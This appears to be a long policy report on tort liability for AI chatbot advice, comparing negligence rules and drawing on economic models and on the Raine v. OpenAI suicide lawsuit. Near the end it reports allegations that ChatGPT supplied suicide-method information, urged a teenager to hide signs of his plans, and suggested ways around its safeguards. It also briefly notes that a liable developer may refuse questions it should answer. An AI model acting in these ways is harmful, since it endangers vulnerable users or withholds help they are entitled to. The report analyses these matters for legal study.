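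Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's *An Economic Case for Comparative Negligence* (1986) argues, in De Mot's account, that when the evidence is uncertain, contributory negligence gives one party the strongest temptation to depart from due care and the other the weakest, while comparative negligence gives both a moderate temptation. If the parties are in similar positions, two moderate departures do less damage in total than one large and one small. Haddock and Curran had also found that the two rules stop being equivalent once courts make mistakes, and for some years this work seemed to settle the matter in favour of comparative negligence.

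In *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argued that the reasoning was flawed, and ran numerical simulations in which other rules sometimes did better. One of their objections, according to De Mot, was that the two parties are often not in similar positions. Another was that moderate departures by both sides aren't always better than a large departure by one.

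The first objection matters a great deal for AI advice, since a company that trains models has little in common with someone typing a question on a phone. If the rate of mistakes stays the same but the developer's precaution again costs 3 dollars and the user's check costs 5.50, the developer takes care under all three rules and only the user needs encouragement. Under contributory negligence the user makes the check, and the total is 10.50 dollars. Under comparative negligence the user skips it, and the total is 11. If the developer's precaution instead cost 7.50 and the check 4, only negligence with no defence would lead both sides to take care. A compromise between the two incentives therefore works best when both sides, rather than just one, are close to not taking care.

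A legislature choosing a rule for chatbots would therefore want evidence from outside the model on how much care each side would take regardless of the rule. If developers would do the valuable safety training anyway, to protect their reputations or avoid other lawsuits, the comparison favours the rule that gives users the strongest incentive to take care. If users check dangerous advice mainly because they don't want to be hurt, it favours the rule with the strongest incentive for developers.

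Mistakes by courts can also lead developers to take too much care. Suppose a developer has already taken due care, the remaining harm is 2 dollars a question, and another layer of warnings would cost 30 cents and prevent 10 cents of harm, so it would be wasteful. If the warnings look good in court and cut the chance of a mistaken finding of negligence from 20% to 2%, the developer will still add them, because with no defence based on the user's fault, its expected liability falls from 40 cents to about 4. Any such defence makes the extra warnings slightly less attractive, because the developer has less liability to avoid.

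Edlin (1994), in *Efficient Standards of Due Care*, argued that courts should hold people to different standards of care under contributory and comparative negligence, and that if they do, the two rules may be equally efficient even when the evidence is uncertain. People often remark that jurors in contributory negligence states go easy on plaintiffs, because a plaintiff found at all at fault recovers nothing. Edlin showed that this leniency may be efficient.

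The second table can illustrate his result. Contributory negligence failed there because the developer expected to escape liability too often by blaming the user. Suppose jurors become more lenient, so that the chance they blame the user falls from 20% to 5% if the user checked, and from 80% to 60% if the user didn't. A careless developer now expects to pay 7.60 dollars, more than the 6.88 it would face after taking care. The user still does better by checking, so both take care, and the total falls to 13.50 dollars, the same as under comparative negligence. If courts adjust like this in practice, the rule a state formally adopts may be a poor guide to how much care people take there.

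### When checking is expensive for most users

When the check costs half of all users 4 dollars and the other half 9, total cost is lowest if only the first half check, at an average of 10 dollars a question. A negligence rule can produce this outcome without anyone having to find out which users are which, even if accurate courts expect everyone to check. Once the developer has spent its 3 dollars on care, the first group checks, while the second would rather bear 8 dollars of expected harm than spend 9 and still bear 2.

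Economists call this self-selection, and some counted it as an advantage of comparative negligence. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar showed that it can happen under every negligence rule. It happens in this example because the user bears the remaining loss under every rule and can compare that loss with her own cost of checking.

But with these figures, contributory negligence protects users only if at least 30% of them check. Suppose checking costs 9 dollars for 80% of users, who therefore don't do it. If the developer skips its precaution, it owes nothing to those users and 10 dollars to each of the other 20%. That averages 2 dollars a question, less than the precaution costs, so the developer stops taking care. If users can't see that it has stopped, they carry on as before and the average total cost rises to 18.80 dollars. Under comparative negligence with an equal split, a careless developer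 owes 10 dollars whether or not the user has checked, so it keeps taking care and the average total cost is 10.60 dollars.

Several papers support the idea that comparative negligence works better when parties, sensibly or not, fall short of the standard. *Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* concludes that when courts set standards too high, comparative negligence leads parties to break them only when doing so is socially desirable. When standards are too low, all negligence rules perform alike. De Mot cites other work that favours comparative negligence when injurers and victims differ among themselves, and when the two sides act in sequence.

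In a long chat, the two sides act one after the other, and the user often goes first. A user who writes that she has stopped her medicine and won't tell her doctor has already shown the carelessness that a jury might later hold against her. Such users are often the people who most need a good answer. Under contributory negligence, they could recover nothing, so a developer would have little financial reason to train its model to answer them carefully. Under comparative negligence, the developer would still owe part of the loss.

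Ogden and Hylton (2015), in *Incentives to Take Care Under Contributory and Comparative Fault*, are more sceptical of the whole comparison. They argue that if courts apply the Hand formula correctly, the two rules differ only in how much wasteful care they produce, meaning care that costs more than it saves. Comparative negligence produces more of it when both parties could be hurt, and contributory negligence produces more when only one could be or when the parties' costs of care differ. Harm from AI advice falls almost entirely on the user, so on Ogden and Hylton's analysis contributory negligence would mostly add checks like the 9-dollar one, which a sensible person would skip once the developer has been careful. This gives contributory negligence no advantage, but it also suggests that comparative negligence wouldn't prevent many injuries that contributory negligence would allow.

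### Working out the percentages

Comparative negligence requires dividing fault by percentage, but courts have no agreed way to calculate the percentages. Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, shows that at least two methods exist and can give radically different results. In the original worked example, a jury might compare what each side saved by being careless. The user saved 4 dollars and the developer 3, so the user bears 57% of the fault. Another jury might compare how much harm each precaution would have prevented by itself. The user's check would have prevented 10 dollars of harm and the developer's precaution 12, so the user bears 45%. On a loss of 100,000 dollars, a user in California would recover about 43,000 dollars under the first method and 55,000 under the second. In a state with a 50% or 51% bar, she would recover nothing under the first method.

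If both sides expect accurate courts and take due care, arbitrariness in how juries divide fault does not harm incentives, because no jury has to calculate the split. It matters more when courts make mistakes, and it can determine whether users check the advice at all if developers are strictly liable with a comparative negligence defence.

De Mot questions the usual view that comparative negligence is the more expensive rule to run. Arguing over percentages costs money, but the rule also changes how much the parties gain from hiring better lawyers. Suppose 100,000 dollars is at stake, the developer's negligence is certain, and spending more on lawyers would raise the chance of clearing the user from 20% to 50%. That increase is worth 30,000 dollars to the user under contributory negligence, because she recovers nothing if she is at all at fault. Under comparative negligence with an equal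 split, it is worth 15,000 dollars. If instead the user's fault is certain and the developer's is in doubt, the same increase in the chance of proving the developer negligent is worth nothing to her under contributory negligence and 15,000 dollars under comparative negligence.

He concludes that comparative negligence may well be cheaper for strong claims, where the developer was badly at fault and the user only slightly. His model covers only the pure form of the rule, and counts only lawyers' fees from when a trial is imminent or under way. It leaves out the weaker claims that users might never bring under a harsher rule.

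### Residual loss and the number of questions

In the worked example, 2 dollars of expected harm per question remain even when both sides take due care. This residual loss comes to 20 million dollars over ten million questions a year, and users bear it under any of the negligence rules. A developer that takes due care owes nothing, so it has no reason to consider this loss when it decides whether to advertise its health features to another million people.

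Shavell proved that, for accidents between strangers, no liability rule that depends only on the harm and on how careful each party was can lead both sides to do the right amount of their activity. Let *h* be the expected harm that each unit of activity causes when everyone is careful, and *q* the part of it that the injurer pays. The injurer will do the right amount only if it bears all the harm it adds, so *q* must equal *h*. The victim bears *h* − *q* and will do the right amount only if that also equals *h*, so *q* must be zero. These conditions conflict because the injurer's payment goes to the victim, so the full loss can't fall on both.

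A tax avoids this problem because the state keeps the money. Shavell notes that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could lead both sides to make the right choice. In the worked example, the developer would pay a tax of 2 dollars on each risky question it answered, and the user would still bear the loss. The tax would have to apply only to risky questions, because a flat charge on every conversation would also discourage harmless ones.

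Users are developers' customers, so the price can sometimes have the same effect as a tax. If users pay for each question, a strictly liable developer adds the 2 dollars to the price, and users ask only the questions that are worth that price to them. Shavell found that this doesn't work for durable goods. A strictly liable maker of lawnmowers charges more for each mower, but someone who already owns one has no reason to mow less often, because the maker will pay for any accident that happens despite due care.

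A chatbot subscription resembles the lawnmower, because once a user has paid for the month, an extra question costs her nothing. A free service doesn't even have a monthly price to discourage her. Under negligence she bears the 2 dollars herself, but she would hold back on idle questions only if she knew about the risk. Shavell cautions that although customers' misjudgment of a risk usually doesn't matter under strict liability, because the seller will compensate them, nobody can be compensated for their own death. A user who underestimates a fatal risk will therefore take too much of it under either rule.

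Shavell's argument about the number of questions applies to anything else that the standard of care leaves out, and his own example is research into safety technology. A court can ask whether a developer used the same training methods as others, but it would struggle to say how much the developer should have spent on inventing a better one. Suppose 5 million dollars of research would halve the residual loss on ten million questions a year, saving 10 million dollars annually. A developer liable only for negligence saves nothing on liability by doing the research, and if the research succeeds, courts may expect more of the developer afterwards. A strictly liable developer would recover the cost within six months. Because AI safety methods are still changing every few months, this incentive to do research may be a stronger reason for strict liability than anything in the comparison of care.

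A developer that pays for every injury may refuse questions it should answer. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that ordinary tort law suits AI fairly well but needs adjusting where much of the benefit goes to people other than the company. A free chatbot is an extreme case because the developer can't raise the price to cover losses that care doesn't prevent.

### Splitting the residual loss

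A court could also divide the residual loss between two careful parties. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that many nations usually divided damages when neither party was at fault or when nobody could tell who was.

How much care each side takes depends heavily on how a court combines the split with fault. Parisi and Fon, in *Comparative Causation*, first model a rule that ignores fault and always divides the loss by how much each side contributed to causing it. Under this rule both sides take too little care, so Brown's worry about halved incentives is justified here. If the developer and user in the worked example always split the harm equally, the check costs the user 4 dollars but saves her only 3, half of the 6 dollars of harm it prevents. She therefore stops checking, and the total cost rises from 9 dollars to 11.

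They then combine sharing with negligence. A party who is the only one at fault bears the whole loss, and the two share it if both were careful or both were careless. In the worked example, each side bears 1 dollar of the residual loss when both take care. A developer that skips its precaution would pay 10 dollars instead of 4, and a user who skips the check would pay 8 instead of 5, so both take care and the total cost stays at 9 dollars.

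Parisi and Fon found that both parties may still take due care under such a rule, but not that they always will, partly because two parties who each expect the other to be careless might both stay careless. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, draw on later proofs that both do take due care under fairly plausible conditions, however the court divides the residual loss. The court can then choose the split for its effect on each side's level of activity. If each side bears 1 dollar of the 2 dollars at stake per question, a developer has some reason not to promote its chatbot for trivial medical questions, and a user who knows the risk has some reason not to ask them, though neither holds back as much as if they bore the full 2 dollars.

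Carbonara and colleagues also work out when sharing the residual loss is better than placing all of it on one party. If one party's activity is much riskier, that party should bear the whole loss, but if one party's activity is much more valuable, the other party should bear it. An equal split is best when the activities are equally risky or equally valuable and do not otherwise differ. Sharing is better than either extreme when the riskier activity is also the more valuable one. In their example, a truck damages a car in bad weather although both drivers were careful, and the truck's journey is both more useful and more dangerous than the car's.

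Health advice looks rather like the truck. A developer that opens its health features to another ten million people adds far more risk, and far more value, than one user who asks ten more questions. In their analysis, sharing also helps when risks are subadditive, meaning that a balanced mix of two activities is safer than a lot of either one, but chatbots are closer to the opposite. A developer's willingness to answer does no harm unless people ask, and each makes the other more dangerous.

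Sharing is also a kind of insurance that doesn't tempt either side to be careless, because a negligent party loses it. In the medication example from the start of the report, an equal split would give each of the five people still injured every year 50,000 dollars instead of nothing. This would cost the developer 250,000 dollars a year, or just over a cent for each of the 20 million conversations. It wouldn't avoid a trial, though, because a court would still have to find that the advice caused the injury and that both sides had been careful.

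## Liability when users cannot see how reliable the AI is

In the worked example, a developer with no liability skips a 3-dollar precaution that would reduce expected harm by 8 dollars for a user who checks the advice. This assumes that the user pays the same price either way. If she could see the precaution, the developer could take it and charge 5 dollars more per question. The user would then be 3 dollars better off and the developer 2 dollars better off, without a lawsuit.

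Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about chainsaws in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). Buyers who understand that a $25 guard prevents $100 of accident losses will pay $25 more for a saw with one. If buyers knew every risk exactly, manufacturers would take every precaution worth its cost, even if they never owed damages.

A user may refuse to pay for a worthwhile precaution for two reasons. She may misjudge its value. If she thinks it saves her 2 dollars instead of 8, she won't pay 3 for it. Or she may know what it is worth but be unable to tell whether the developer has taken it. A developer that skips it can then charge as much as one that doesn't, so she expects developers to skip it and refuses to pay extra. Chatbot users face both problems. They can judge a chatbot's manner in a minute, but to find out how often it is wrong about epilepsy drugs, they would need a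 neurologist to grade hundreds of its answers.

### Can market pressure replace liability?

Real buyers know less than this, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that they often know enough about widely sold products. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after an outbreak of *E. coli* killed one person and made sixty ill. Reporters and regulators have the most reason to investigate products that many people use, and large firms have the most to lose from a bad reputation.

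If these pressures already lead a firm to take a precaution, liability adds no safety but still costs money. On average, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive. Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no measurable gain in safety as liability grew. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, though they do not call for an immediate change in the law.

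One weakness of market pressure is that buyers react to the dangers they have heard about, which may not be the real ones. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, but a US study later attributed the acceleration to the drivers.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that Polinsky and Shavell had judged liability by a test that markets and regulators would also fail. Polinsky and Shavell had dismissed liability because a few rough studies didn't prove that it makes products safer, yet their evidence for market pressure was a handful of episodes and some counts of news stories. Markets also react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits uncover some of the news that buyers and regulators react to, so market and regulatory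 pressure might weaken without lawsuits. And if liability and regulation do the same job, that isn't a reason to abolish one rather than the other. Polinsky and Shavell defended their view in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and gets plenty of press, so on Polinsky and Shavell's argument the market should discipline OpenAI well. But they also say market pressure is weak when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. Harm from bad advice is often both rare and hard to trace. If someone rests at home on a chatbot's advice and dies of a blood clot, the death certificate will list the clot, and the family may never read the conversation. Regulation is weaker too. A new drug goes through several phases of clinical trials, while a general-purpose chatbot's advice about taking it goes through no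 comparable testing.

Goldberg and Zipursky's point about publicity also applies to the lawsuits of 2026, since much of what the public knows about those conversations comes from the families' complaints. However, a court may be as ignorant as the buyers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators don't realise the shield is worth having, a jury may not either.

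### An expert and an AI of unknown reliability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies users who cannot see how reliable the AI is, rather than users who misjudge it. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe and a risky treatment for a client. The safe treatment gives her no benefit and harms nobody, while the risky one gives her a benefit of *V* but has a probability *q* of causing the client harm *H*, which is larger than *V*. If the client is harmed, the expert herself loses *d*, which represents the damage to her reputation and her concern for the client. In most of the analysis, *V* is less than *q*(*H* + *d*), so without more information she should choose the safe treatment.

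The expert can buy a recommendation from an AI. With probability *r* the AI is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating and the recommendation is correct with probability 1/2, so overall it is correct with probability (1 + *r*)/2. Everyone knows the baseline value of *r*, which depends on the state of the technology. The developer can raise *r* above the baseline by paying for better data and testing, but the expert sees only the price. If the AI recommends the risky treatment, she can pay *k* to check the recommendation. The check exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm.

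Under *operator liability*, the expert compensates the client for *H*. Under *developer liability*, the developer pays if the expert followed the AI's recommendation to use the risky treatment.

Operator liability gives the expert the right incentive to check, because she bears the full loss from a bad decision. In an example from De Chiara and colleagues, with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, a liable expert ignores the AI if its reliability is below about 14%. She checks each recommendation of the risky treatment if reliability is between 14% and 89%, and follows it without checking if reliability is above 89%. A planner who cared equally about everyone would want her to do the same.

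Under developer liability, she no longer bears *H*. Even without the AI's advice, she would then expect to lose only 1.2 (0.3 × 4) from the risky treatment, compared with a gain of 4. She therefore follows every recommendation of the risky treatment and never checks.

According to Proposition 1, an expert with more of her own at stake may still check the AI's recommendation, but not always when she should. If the AI is very unreliable, a liable expert would stay with the safe treatment, while an expert who is free of liability may buy the recommendation anyway, check it and accept the risk.

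At any given level of reliability in De Chiara and colleagues' model, freeing an expert from liability can make her take more risk but never less. If checking and then acting is worthwhile for an expert who would owe the client *H*, it must be at least as worthwhile for one who would owe nothing. They also describe the opposite problem, in which an expert free of liability is too cautious because she knows she won't bother to check, fears for her reputation and so doesn't use the AI. But the conditions in their proof could hold only if a check caught more than 100% of hallucinations.

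### Why hidden reliability matters

The drawback of operator liability is that the developer has no reason to invest in reliability. The expert using the AI won't pay more for an improvement she can't see, and the developer owes no damages when the AI is wrong. The developer therefore provides only the baseline reliability that the expert expects.

If the operator could see how reliable the AI is, the developer could charge for improving it, and operator liability would lead both sides to the best choices. The argument for developer liability in this model therefore depends on reliability being hidden. De Chiara and colleagues note that Hay and Spier found a similar result for ordinary products in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). If users can see how safe a product is and can afford to pay for the harm they cause, making them liable is enough. If they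 can't afford it, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may help.

Users can learn something about an AI's reliability from published test results, which both OpenAI and outside researchers produce. But a user would have to find the results, trust them and know whether they still apply to the current model. Even then, she could infer little from them about the particular answer on her screen.

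A developer could also promise to pay for its AI's mistakes. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, since the company will bear the cost. By contrast, some developers use disclaimers to tell users to verify the output.

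### How the best rule changes as AI improves

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a third rule, *conditional developer liability*, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked the recommendation. The table applies all three rules to the values in their illustration, including its cost of investment, on the assumption that a court can find out whether the expert checked and what she found. Each cell gives the total gain per decision, net of all harm and costs, followed by what the expert does and how reliable the AI becomes.

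| Baseline reliability | Operator liability | Developer liability | Conditional developer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 (checks, 50%) | 0.99 (doesn't check, 63%) | 1.19 (checks, 53%) |
| 70% | 1.74 (checks, 70%) | 1.78 (doesn't check, 80%) | 1.79 (checks, 72%) |
| 90% | 2.36 (doesn't check, 90%) | 2.60 (doesn't check, 98%) | 2.40 (checks, 92%) |

At a baseline of 50%, the expert's checks are worth more than the developer's investment, so operator liability beats ordinary developer liability. At 90%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the developer improves the AI most if it is liable without conditions. Developer liability becomes the better of the two rules at a baseline of about 65%. More generally, operator liability can be better only where it leads the expert to check, and developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough (Proposition 2). If the risk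 is so low that the expert would choose the risky treatment even without advice, developer liability is better at every baseline, because she makes the same choices under either rule.

A law written for one generation of models may therefore be a poor fit for the next. But the percentages come from invented values, and nobody has measured where medical chatbots would fall on this scale.

Better checking by people can also make the AI worse. If an expert catches 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer expects to pay 80% less in damages for each one, so its incentive to prevent them falls by 80%. Some of this reduction is sensible, because reliability is worth less when the expert catches most mistakes. But Proposition 3 shows that the developer may cut its investment too far, since it ignores what the expert would gain from a better AI. The proposition also shows that a higher baseline can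 reduce the total gain by making the expert stop checking while her checks are still worthwhile.

Conditional liability looks attractive at the two lower baselines, because the expert checks and the developer still invests a little. At a 90% baseline, the expert keeps checking only to make sure the developer would have to pay, which is wasteful. At higher baselines, she stops checking, so the developer owes nothing and stops investing.

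The rule also depends on evidence of what a check showed. If the expert can prove that she ran a check but nobody can prove its result, she will run one, ignore the result and choose the risky treatment, knowing that the developer is liable. At a baseline of 50%, the total gain then falls to 0.86, below the 1.12 under operator liability. Under Proposition 4, operator liability can beat both kinds of developer liability only when the result of a check is unprovable, the expert has little of her own at stake, checking is worthwhile and the baseline is neither very low nor very high.

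Dividing the liability gives each side part of its incentive. If the expert always bears 40% of *H*, the developer keeps 60% of its incentive to invest, provided she checks as often as before. Unlike comparative negligence, the rules in the model do not depend on whether the developer was careful. A court can order the developer to hand over records that users never see. If those records show how much care it took, a negligence rule could make it invest and still leave users a reason to check.

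### When the user is the victim

A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot usually harms herself rather than a client. De Chiara and colleagues cover this case in an extension. If the user suffers all the harm, the absence of liability has the same effect as operator liability: she has every reason to check the advice, and the developer has no reason to invest. If the developer must compensate her in full, she acts like the expert who faces no liability.

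Full compensation is impossible when the user dies. The model does not cover that case, but extending it is a fairly direct inference. Damages go to the family, so the user has as much reason to be careful as if nobody were liable, while the developer still expects to pay. Suppose the user's own loss is 24, equal to *H* + *d* in the illustration, and the developer owes her family 20. She would check at baselines of 50% and 70% but not at 90%, and the developer would invest at all three. Counting the damages as a transfer to the family, the totals would be 1.19, 1.79 and 2.60, which match the best figure in each row of the table.

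On this reasoning, developer liability is most justified for fatal advice, where it does least to make users less careful. It is harder to justify for a loss that money can repair, such as a tenant's deposit. A tenant who expects full compensation has little reason to show the chatbot's clause to a lawyer, so it makes more sense to compensate only tenants who checked. This is in effect strict liability with contributory negligence as a defence. Courts would have to decide what counts as a check. A call to a pharmacist surely would, but asking the same chatbot again, as Bowen Wan reportedly did many times, is less likely to expose a mistake.

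The inference also depends on the model's assumption that users correctly guess what the developer has invested, even though they can't see it. A user who trusts the AI as much as Sam Nelson allegedly did won't check its advice, whoever is liable. The developer's investment is then the main protection, which strengthens the case for making the developer liable. De Chiara and colleagues cite *Business Strategy and Regulation of Generative AI Firms* (2024), in which Llanes and Madio analyse users who misperceive the risks of AI, and remedies such as transparency mandates and compulsory risk management.

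The model also treats the user's opportunities to check the AI's output as fixed, although developers partly decide them. De Chiara and colleagues also describe *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), in which Chen and Hua let the firm choose both how much to invest in safety and how much control to leave to users. For example, a tenant has a chance to catch a mistake in a message to a landlord only if the AI drafts the message without sending it.

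### Liability along the supply chain

Many people use chatbots that a deployer has built on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Accidents cost these firms money through fines and lost reputation, and both the firms and the developer can pay for training that makes accidents rarer. The paper first assumes that the developer bears none of the accident costs. The developer may still invest in safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the value of the extra safety when they bargain over the fee. Competition, however, generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

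Tsoy then considers what happens when the developer is liable. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, it changes who pays damages but not safety spending or profits, as in Coase's example of the doctor and the confectioner. The developer raises its fee to cover the damages it now expects to pay, and the firms can afford the higher fee because they expect to pay that much less in damages.

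Additional liability can raise or lower safety spending. When firms pay for access by use, safety spending in the model rises and falls with the accident cost that training can remove, multiplied by the margin. The margin is roughly the most a customer would pay for one unit of the firms' product, minus the costs that no training can remove. Suppose the margin is 50 cents and the removable cost is 2 cents, so that multiplying them gives 100. If new liability adds 1 cent of removable cost and 1 cent of unremovable cost, the result is 49 × 3 = 147, and safety spending rises. If it adds 0.2 cents of removable cost and 10 cents of unremovable cost, the result is 40 × 2.2 = 88, and spending falls. The unremovable part works like a tax on every sale, shrinking the business and therefore what it gains from safer AI.

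This counts against strict liability where much of the harm is truly unpreventable, though less so where new research could prevent it.

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion from De Chiara and colleagues about moving liability to the developer, mainly because the two models differ in what buyers can see. Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested in safety when they negotiate the fee, so the fee can reward that investment. A hospital group that runs its own tests before signing a contract may have this information. A start-up that picks a model from a price list probably doesn't, so in its case the choice of who is liable could affect safety.

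The result that moving liability changes only the fee also depends on every firm being able to pay its share. If a small app company can't pay all of its share, moving the unpaid part to the developer adds a cost that no firm bore before. In Tsoy's terms, this is new liability, so it could raise or lower safety spending, depending on how much of the harm training can prevent.

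## How courts treat a user's own fault

Economic models assume the court learns whether the user took care. In a real lawsuit, the developer has to raise the user's carelessness as a defence, and there are several defences it can choose from. Some reduce the award and others defeat the claim altogether, so the choice of defence can matter more than the percentage of fault.

### The developer's defences

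The table shows the main defences, roughly as California courts apply them.

| Defence | What the developer has to show | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | The user was careless, and this contributed to the injury | The award falls by the user's share of the fault |
| Misuse | The user did something so unusual that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it | The product claim fails |
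| Assumption of risk | The user knew of the danger and chose to face it | Usually the same as comparative fault |
| Unreasonable reliance | No sensible person would have acted on the answer | A claim for misrepresentation fails |
| Contract terms | The user agreed not to rely on the answers, or to give up claims | Weak against claims for physical injury |

Misuse is a narrower defense than the word suggests, because it covers only uses the maker could not foresee. Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse in the everyday sense, but every chair maker expects it, so it counts at most as comparative fault. OpenAI would likewise struggle to argue that health questions are unforeseeable, since so many people ask them.

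Assumption of risk requires knowledge of the particular danger. Bowen Wan reportedly kept raising worries about her taper, which suggests she had that knowledge. But if ChatGPT described her seizures as part of recovery, as her family alleges, its answers may have led her to dismiss a correct suspicion.

Reliance matters most when bad advice costs somebody money, because the usual claim is then negligent misrepresentation, and the plaintiff must prove it was reasonable to rely on the statement. A saver who moved her pension because of one chatbot answer could fail to prove this and lose the whole case, without the court dividing fault.

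### Daly v. General Motors

In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court decided that a plaintiff's own carelessness should count in a strict liability case, even though strict liability doesn't depend on the defendant's carelessness. Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal barrier on a freeway, the driver's door came open, and he fell out and died. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors replied that he had not worn a seat belt or locked the door, and offered evidence that he had been drinking.

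Before *Daly*, a victim in California who carelessly failed to notice a product's defect collected full damages, but one who noticed it and unreasonably kept using the product collected nothing. Since *Daly*, juries reduce the award in both cases by the victim's share of the fault.

Critics of the idea said nobody can compare a person's carelessness with a flaw in a door latch. The majority thought juries would be able to. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, objecting that the decision brought negligence back into a doctrine that was supposed to be about the product.

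The majority also expected manufacturers to stay careful, because a carmaker can't assume that the people its defects injure will be blameworthy. AI developers know more about their customers, because people tell chatbots that they have stopped their medicine or are ignoring their doctor. A developer could use its logs to estimate how often users hurt by a given type of answer would be partly at fault. If those users' average share of the fault were 40%, a strictly liable developer would expect fixing the answer to save it 40% less in damages than if they bore no fault.

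*Daly* also does not guarantee that users check. In the worked example, when the developer is strictly liable, a user checks only if carelessness would cost her more than half of the loss. A jury is supposed to set her share according to how blameworthy she was, whether or not that share would make anyone else careful.

A Texas rule could matter more for chatbots than the percentages of fault. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that a consumer has no duty to look for a defect in a product, though other kinds of carelessness still count as fault. If a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect, a user who doesn't check it against another source isn't at fault, because checking would be looking for a defect. A user who lied to the chatbot about her other medicines could still be at fault. But the rule rests on the idea that buyers may assume a product is sound, so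 a court could decline to extend it to a product with a notice saying it makes mistakes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Raine and Raine's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Another alleges a breach of California's unfair competition law. The other two are a wrongful death claim, which compensates the family, and a survival action, which recovers what Adam could have claimed himself.

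According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within months it was his closest confidant. His parents blame features of the GPT-4o model, including its memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to affirm whatever he felt. They allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with perfunctory references to crisis services. When he uploaded photographs of an injury, it allegedly recognised a medical emergency but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden.

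The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards. They allege, Bloomberg Government reports, that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on such conversations before Adam died. The new allegation matters to the division of fault because California courts generally don't reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the defendant caused the harm intentionally.

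In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. It also relied on its terms of use, under which Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and should not have bypassed its protective measures, according to Davies (2025) in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the rules forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Under another term, users were not to treat its output as a "sole source of truth or factual information".

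In the filing, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management. It says he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that he had asked people for help and got no response. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company complains that his parents quoted selectively from his chats. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and by 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret.

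The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else and had even accused Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Edelson has a good point about misuse, because a company that writes a rule against discussing self-harm, and trains its model for conversations that break the rule, has plainly foreseen those conversations. OpenAI has a better argument if Adam disguised his requests, since a safeguard can't respond to a danger the user conceals. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around the safeguards, and a jury would have to read the transcripts to decide.

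The hundred referrals both help and hurt OpenAI. They suggest that another referral would have achieved little, so the parents need to show that some other precaution would have saved their son, such as ending the conversation, refusing the information or alerting an adult. But the referrals also show that the model detected the danger more than 100 times, and the parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Repeatedly telling a customer to see a doctor doesn't do much to excuse a pharmacist who then sells him the dangerous drug.

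OpenAI's argument that other people ignored Adam could reduce what it pays, even though nobody has sued those people. California applies joint and several liability only to economic losses, such as lost income. For other losses, each defendant pays only its own share, and a jury can assign shares to people outside the lawsuit. Suppose a jury valued the loss of Adam's companionship at 1 million dollars and put 70% of the fault on OpenAI, 10% on Adam and 20% on other people. OpenAI would owe 700,000 dollars for that loss. On economic losses of 100,000 dollars, it would owe 90,000, because only Adam's share would be deducted.

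If a jury found that the parents had been careless, that could also reduce their damages. But it would be hard to blame parents for failing to guard against a danger they had never heard of. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026 after talking to ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy. Habib said his family had felt the boy was "totally safe". *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes his suit, one of the newest.

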